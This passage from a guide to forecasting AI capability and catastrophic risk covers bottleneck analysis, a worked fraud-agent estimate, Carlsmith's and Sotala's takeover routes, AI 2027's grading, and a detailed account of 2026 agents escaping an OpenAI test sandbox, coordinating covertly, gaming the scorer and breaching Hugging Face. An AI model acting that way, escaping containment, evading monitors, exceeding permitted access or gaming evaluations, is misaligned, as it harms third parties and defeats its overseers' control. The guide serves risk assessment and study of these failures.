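| Missing data | Physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between theories | Often, by building new instruments |
| Complexity | Small errors ruin long forecasts of chaotic systems | Rarely by predicting, sometimes by steering |
| Human constraints | Clinical trials have to follow legal rules | Often, but people may resist |
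| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

The *speed of the outside world* limits the gain from faster thinking. Suppose a project takes 12 months: three months of thinking and nine months of experiments that must be done in sequence. Instant thinking would shorten it only to nine months. If the system also found a laboratory method that was three times as fast, the project would take three months. Amodei suggests, for example, that researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

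For *missing data*, the assessor should find out whether anybody has already collected the information. Parts of CRISPR, a natural immune system in bacteria, were known in the 1980s, but scientists took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In such cases, more intelligence might bring a discovery forward by years. Amodei thinks AI could make major biological discoveries of this kind at least ten times as frequent. If the data does not exist, someone has to build an instrument to produce it.

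*Complexity* is harder to overcome. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson explain that uncertainty grows exponentially in a chaotic system. After about ten days, detailed weather simulations predict the weather less accurately than historical averages do. If errors doubled every day, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about ten days.

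Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that a capable agent would steer events instead of predicting them, as a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. But steering needs frequent feedback, and an opponent who reacts quickly can undo small interventions. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain may make precise, long-term control of a person harder. That would not prevent ordinary persuasion of large groups, which only has to succeed on average.

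*Human constraints* depend on the system's motives. Amodei assumes an AI that respects the law and doesn't want to harm people, so a clinical trial takes as long as the rules require. A hostile system could ignore the rules, but it would still face people who refused to cooperate or tried to stop it. Those people already belong in *D*, so the assessor should not also subtract the delays they cause under human constraints.

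*Physical law* sets the only permanent limits on the list, but those limits may be far above what a system needs. For example, the speed of light does not prevent a system from stealing the money in a bank account.

Amodei expects these limits to reduce the effect of AI that improves AI, because extra intelligence helps less when something else is scarce. A reader replied in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* that his essay seems to describe systems like the best humans but much faster, and gives no reason for progress to stop there. A more intelligent system might find workarounds that the best humans would miss. But an assessor should assume a workaround exists only if she can name one and estimate how long it would take.

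### An estimate adjusted for opposition and delay

The Leeds agent would need the manager to approve one bad payment of just over £20,000 to pass £50,000 in the week. In the trials she approved 15 per cent of bad requests, so a simple estimate of the agent's chance of success is 15 per cent.

That estimate leaves out the bank. Suppose the bank holds every payment for two working days, and the clerk can recall any payment still on hold when she does her Friday evening check. She can then recall Thursday's and Friday's payments, so the agent can misdirect only £18,000 by itself, instead of £30,000, and needs the manager to approve more than £32,000 by Wednesday. The manager decides on such requests in time in 80 per cent of cases. The bank also screens large payments with fraud-detection software, which has missed half of the false invoices in tests.

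| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves the payment | 15% | 15% |
| She does so by Wednesday | 80% | 12% |
| The bank's software misses the fraud | 50% | 6% |

An even chance at the last step means *P* and *D* are equal there. The assessor can use the contest formula to see how better AI on either side would change the result.

| Change | Chance of success, *m* = 1 | Chance of success, *m* = 3 |
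|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| The bank's software becomes twice as strong | 4% | 1% |
| The agent becomes twice as good at faking invoices | 8% | 11% |
| Both | 6% | 6% |

Even an agent that always fooled the bank would succeed only 12 per cent of the time, because it would still need the manager's approval by Wednesday. Her approval rate is also the largest source of uncertainty. Its range of 3 to 38 per cent gives the overall estimate of 6 per cent a range of about 1 to 15 per cent. The calculation assumes that the manager and the software make independent mistakes. An invoice that fools her is probably better than average and so more likely to fool the software too, which would make the estimate too low. But she may check a request for £32,000 more carefully than she checked the trial requests, which would make the estimate too high.

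## Turning the assessment into a forecast and checking it against events

The 6 per cent estimate for the Leeds agent covers one week and one version of the agent. Over several years, models improve, copies get cheaper and people hand over more authority, so the estimate has to change. A forecast gives a date by which a system could bring about the outcome, or a probability that it could do so by a given date.

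### Dating a route by its last item

The assessor starts by writing the route down as a series of steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly discuss human extinction from AI in vague terms, and draws flowcharts that lead from a hazard, such as a model with a dangerous ability, to an event and then to the harm. A flowchart is useful for dating because each box in it needs particular resources and abilities. For each of these items, the assessor then:

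1. sets a threshold, which is the level at which the step would work against the opposition she expects;
2. records the present level and how fast it is growing, with a range;
3. calculates when the item will reach its threshold.

The route opens when the last item arrives. For an item that doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

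The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Going from 500 copies to 4,000, for example, takes three.

Suppose that in January 2027 a company wants to know when a team of AI agents could run a drug-screening programme without scientists. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Present level | Threshold | Doubling time (range) | Arrives | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | 16 hours | 128 hours | 4 months (3 to 6) | January 2028 | October 2027 to July 2028 |
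| Monthly budget | $50,000 | $200,000 | 9 months (6 to 15) | July 2028 | January 2028 to July 2029 |
| Copies | 500 | 4,000 | 7 months (5 to 10) | October 2028 | April 2028 to July 2029 |
| Automated experiments per week | 250 | 1,000 | 24 months (18 to 36) | January 2031 | January 2030 to January 2033 |

The route opens in January 2031, when the laboratory is ready. If task length doubled every two months instead of every four, the system would reach the required length six months sooner, but the route would still open in January 2031. Halving the laboratory's doubling time would open the route two years earlier.

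Mistakes about thresholds also matter most for slow items. If the agents needed to complete 256-hour tasks, they would reach that threshold four months later than forecast, which is still early. But if they needed to run 2,000 experiments a week, the route would not be available until January 2033.

Before accepting the date, the assessor should look for a way around the slow item. Suppose the agents could pay a contractor to run the missing experiments once their budget reached $800,000 a month. Reaching that budget takes four doublings, or 36 months, so from January 2030 the agents would no longer need the company's own laboratory.

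The calculation needs adjusting in three situations.

*Several items may arrive at about the same time.* If each of four independent items has an even chance of arriving by a certain date, the chance that all four have arrived by then is about 6 per cent, so the latest of the four central dates is too early a forecast for the whole route. This hardly matters in the drug-screening example, because one item is expected much later than the rest.

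*The threshold may move.* If a system's hacking strength doubles every four months and the strength of the defences it must beat doubles every six months, its strength relative to those defences doubles only every 12 months (1 ÷ (1/4 − 1/6)).

Some items don't grow smoothly. A manager can grant an agent authority over a bank account in an afternoon, or refuse for ten years. For such an item, a probability for each year is a better forecast than a doubling time.

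### Carlsmith's six premises

Some forecasts give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed year instead of predicting its date. In the best-known example, Carlsmith broke the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, plan, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
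| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
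| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Laying out the premises lets critics see exactly where they disagree, but small changes to the premises can greatly change the overall estimate. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points gives an overall estimate of 12 per cent, and lowering them by the same amount gives 2 per cent. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. A year later he revised it to more than 10 per cent, a shift that modest changes to the premises could easily produce.

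A chain like this tends to produce too low an estimate. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each additional step tends to reduce the product whether or not it adds a real obstacle. If someone divided the fifth premise into three steps and cautiously gave each 60 per cent, the premise would fall from 40 per cent to 22 per cent. Forecasters can also easily forget that each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people have failed to control them at least once, and further failure is more likely than it looks from today. Carlsmith knew of these problems and added an appendix on the dangers of multi-step arguments.

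Carlsmith also says that he is examining one specific worry among many, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of all the risk from AI.

### Sotala's alternative routes

Critics sometimes object that stories of AI catastrophe need a long series of events to go a particular way. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replies that there are several routes, any of which could be enough, so people would have to block all of them. He describes four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage:

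- *Hardware overhang*: computers become powerful before anyone knows how to use them for general intelligence, and a new algorithm then makes it possible to run thousands or millions of AIs cheaply.
- *Speed explosion*: AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner.
- *Intelligence explosion*: AIs design more intelligent AIs, which do the same.
- *Gradual shift*: organisations automate one task after another to save money, until AI systems run large parts of society.

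If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)

If four routes are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 per cent. But routes often depend on the same thing, and a forecaster who ignores this can make the total too high. Suppose all four require developers to lose control of their systems, which has a 10 per cent chance, and each route then has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the total is only about 9 per cent. Sotala points out that his routes can also feed into one another. For instance, a hardware overhang could set off a speed explosion.

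A longer list of routes doesn't necessarily mean more risk either. Sotala's later summary lists alternatives under headings such as the source of the AI's capability, the way it becomes autonomous, and whether there is one AI or several. There are 324 ways to combine one entry from each heading, ignoring the threshold at which an AI stops cooperating. Many of these combinations divide up possibilities that a shorter list already covered, so an assessor who gave each one a probability of even a tenth of a per cent would reach a large total just because the list was detailed.

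Carlsmith's chain and Sotala's alternatives are compatible. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises concern the combined effect of many systems, so they already include several of Sotala's routes, and adding those routes to his 5 per cent estimate would count them twice. Each route opens when the last item it requires arrives, and the outcome becomes possible when the first route opens. If many routes are of similar length, the first may open well before the central date for any one of them.

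### AI 2027 and its grading

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a more elaborate forecast. It combines separate projections of computing power, when AI would match the best programmers, how much AI would then speed up research, what goals AI systems would have, and how well companies would protect their models from theft. In the resulting month-by-month story, a leading company has a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The writers presented the story as one plausible course of events, and some of them expected things to take longer.

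Early in 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 become about 35, so the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because a route is complete only when its slowest necessary item is ready, and an average pace can hide a slow item. If computing power were on schedule but the necessary skills were advancing at half the predicted pace, the programmer would arrive in early 2029. The projections also depend on one another, since a shortage of chips would slow both the training of new models and the research that AI does. The grading covered only the opening months, and events in 2025 could hardly test the dramatic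 part of the story, which depends on AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

It helps considerably to publish predictions that somebody can grade within a year. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, but that is a long time to wait for feedback. An assessor can get it sooner by forecasting individual items in the assessment, such as whether a model will finish a given test by June. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, while one who gave 90 and 80 per cent to two events that happened, and 30 and 10 per cent to two that did not, scores about 0.04.

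### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is a good case for checking the method because OpenAI published a detailed chronology and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the records of about 1,300 agents. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated, with some safeguards turned off so that the results would show what the models could do.

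| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with a task it can't complete tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving one another notes on an internal service that supplies software |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
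| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have had an administrator's control of the service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents with the attack |

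Suppose an assessor had gone through the working list of resources and abilities on 7 July. The next table compares what the agents had with what she would probably have recorded.

| Item | What the agents had | What she would have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Reasoning budgets, some far beyond those in OpenAI's public products | The same |
| Copies | Tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board | The right number, but as separate agents |
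| Knowledge | Passwords that people had left exposed online, and one another's discoveries | Only what OpenAI had supplied |
| Money and physical means | Nothing significant, and they needed neither | The same |
| Delegated authority | Permission to install software, but none to enter other companies' systems | The same, perhaps with too much faith in the barriers |
| Hacking | Enough skill to find flaws that nobody had reported | A high rating, since the test measured this |
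| Persuasion | Enough to recruit other agents | A rating based on human listeners |
| Strategising | Great persistence and some division of labour, but poor judgement | An uncertain rating |

She would have predicted the central ability correctly but missed the coordination. The working list covers coordination, since its entry for copies includes how well they share work, but OpenAI had designed the environment to keep the agents apart. Only somebody who knew about the notes in May would have had a reason to expect the agents to coordinate. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of those messages in early July.

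METR concludes that, by coordinating, the agents reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar skill probably could not have reached alone. It estimates that one agent, which took charge of several projects, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others.

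The group was less formidable than you might expect from its size. METR never saw it achieve its main aim, a general way to fool the program that scored the test, and could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents had quickly found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they did not rely on it because they believed the scoring program would check how they got the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never set up.

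The model's size would have given little warning of the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was unusually persistent, but on many of its tasks persistence achieved nothing. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An assessment of power alone would not have included these facts, because they concern what drove the agents to look for another way.

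An assessor could also have forecast the wrong outcome, such as theft of money or of a model's weights, when the agents were trying to get better marks. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. In both accounts, Hugging Face was only a means to an end, and a list of attractive targets might not have included it.

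Explaining an event afterwards is much easier than predicting it, so a forecast is most fairly judged by the evidence available at the time, in this case on 7 July. By then, agents had escaped their restrictions in May and again in June, OpenAI had repaired the particular faults it knew about, and similar agents were about to spend days on the same sort of test. This evidence supported a forecast that some of them would probably get out again within the week, though not that Hugging Face would be the victim. The forecast would have come true on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

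### Other cases of unauthorised access in 2026

Later reports show that the incident was not unique, though the evidence about them is thinner.

- In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had got past the controls on a government statistics site. Investigators found no patient records among the files.
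- Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data. The Spanish data protection agency was investigating.
- Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions agents that entered a research organisation's private data and altered another party's database during training or testing.
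- In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent, while related attacks had obtained passwords or keys for cloud services at two other companies.

These cases are good evidence that agents can carry out several steps of an intrusion on real systems, but poor evidence of how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* cites a figure that is easy to misuse. South Korea's financial regulator reported 40 hacking incidents at 37 companies in about five weeks, but that was a count of all reported incidents, not of attacks by AI. The article also says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since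 September, mostly through familiar weaknesses, and that Amazon described a campaign against universities in which some long attempts failed.

A single incident can still help to decide between forecasters. Suppose one gave an event a 5 per cent chance of happening within the year and another gave it 20 per cent. If the event happens, the odds that the second forecaster has the better model of the world rise fourfold. If it does not happen, the odds move in favour of the first by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80), so a year without the event is weak evidence for the lower forecast.

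### Bostrom's expected order of abilities

Bostrom's 2014 book contains a more general prediction that we can now check against events. He gave no timetable for his six superpowers, but his main illustration of a takeover puts them in an order. In Sotala's summary of this "classic" story, an AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI, uses that skill to become far more intelligent, escapes to the internet, gathers resources in secret, and finally strikes.

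Abilities have so far arrived in a different order. AI systems out-argued elite debaters in text chats and completed a simulated attack on a company's network while expert reviewers were still clearly rejecting agents' independent research. They also escaped from a test environment before they could do AI research without people. Judging by the freelance projects and the shop in San Francisco, they are still weak at earning money. None of these results meets Bostrom's standard for a superpower.

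One reason for the difference is that language models learn from human writing. In Bostrom's illustration, a system first becomes very good at programming AI and then has to develop its social skills. A language model learns from examples of argument, computer code and much else in the same training.

The actual order is reassuring in one way, because systems that get out while their judgement is still poor leave plenty of evidence. The OpenAI agents, for example, left more than 70,000 messages and files. But people had months of such evidence in 2026 and did not act on much of it in time. Bostrom could also still be right about what happens once AI research no longer needs human judgement, because no system has reached that point.

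### Recurrent errors and their signs

| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted item | Every item on the list is something a test already measures | Ask what a group, a helper or an accident could add |
| Stale measurement | The rating has no date, or comes from an older model, a smaller budget or fewer copies | Give each rating an expiry date |
| Vivid scenario | The forecast names companies, months and motives, and has no estimate for other routes | Estimate the plain outcome first, then the details |
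| Assumed independence | The calculation multiplies small numbers that share a cause | Ask what single event would change several of them at once |

*Omitted items* are the hardest errors for assessors to notice in their own lists. In 2025, Chin pointed out that people usually picture an AI risk as coming from one agent, and recommended mapping the interactions between agents. That was more than seven months before the first notes appeared at OpenAI, so an assessor could have found the gap by comparing their own list with other people's.

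Measurements can become misleading within weeks. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more often as training went on. A test at the start of that run would have understated how often they did this by the end.

Vivid scenarios seem more likely as they gain detail, although each added detail can only make them less likely. In one of Sotala's stories, Google follows its strategy AI's advice until it becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code written by the AI secretly sabotages rival projects. This story can't be more probable than the bare claim that some company comes to depend on an AI's advice. News reports have a similar effect. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the Australian case as the hacking of a national healthcare database,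 which sounds much worse than access to unpublished files on a statistics site.

*Assumed independence* also affects estimates of how well defences work. If three barriers each stop 90 per cent of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through. If all three depend on the same software, a flaw in it could let through one in ten. At OpenAI, a single internal service gave the agents both a place to leave messages and a way out to the internet. The company now plans to use several barriers that do not rely on one another.

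### When to reassess

A forecast should include a date for the next check. A cautious rule is to measure each item again before it could reach its threshold at the fastest plausible rate of growth. In the drug-screening example, task length is three doublings below its threshold and might double every three months, so the company should measure it again within nine months. If task length were already at 80 per cent of its threshold, the same rate would allow only about a month.

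Some events call for a new assessment immediately:

- The developer trains the model further or replaces it.
- Somebody gives the system a new tool, connection or permission.
- The system gets longer tasks or more computing time for each one. At OpenAI, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.
- More copies start to use the same service, even if they have separate tasks.
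- A defender or rival gains or loses an important ability.
- The system does something that the last assessment ruled out, even if it causes no harm.

The last of these would have prompted a reassessment at OpenAI in May. The company has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what models write as they reason, and says the new system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Even 30 minutes may be too long for some attacks. Eurasia Review cites a case Microsoft described in November, in which an AI agent extracted protected data within five minutes of its first search.
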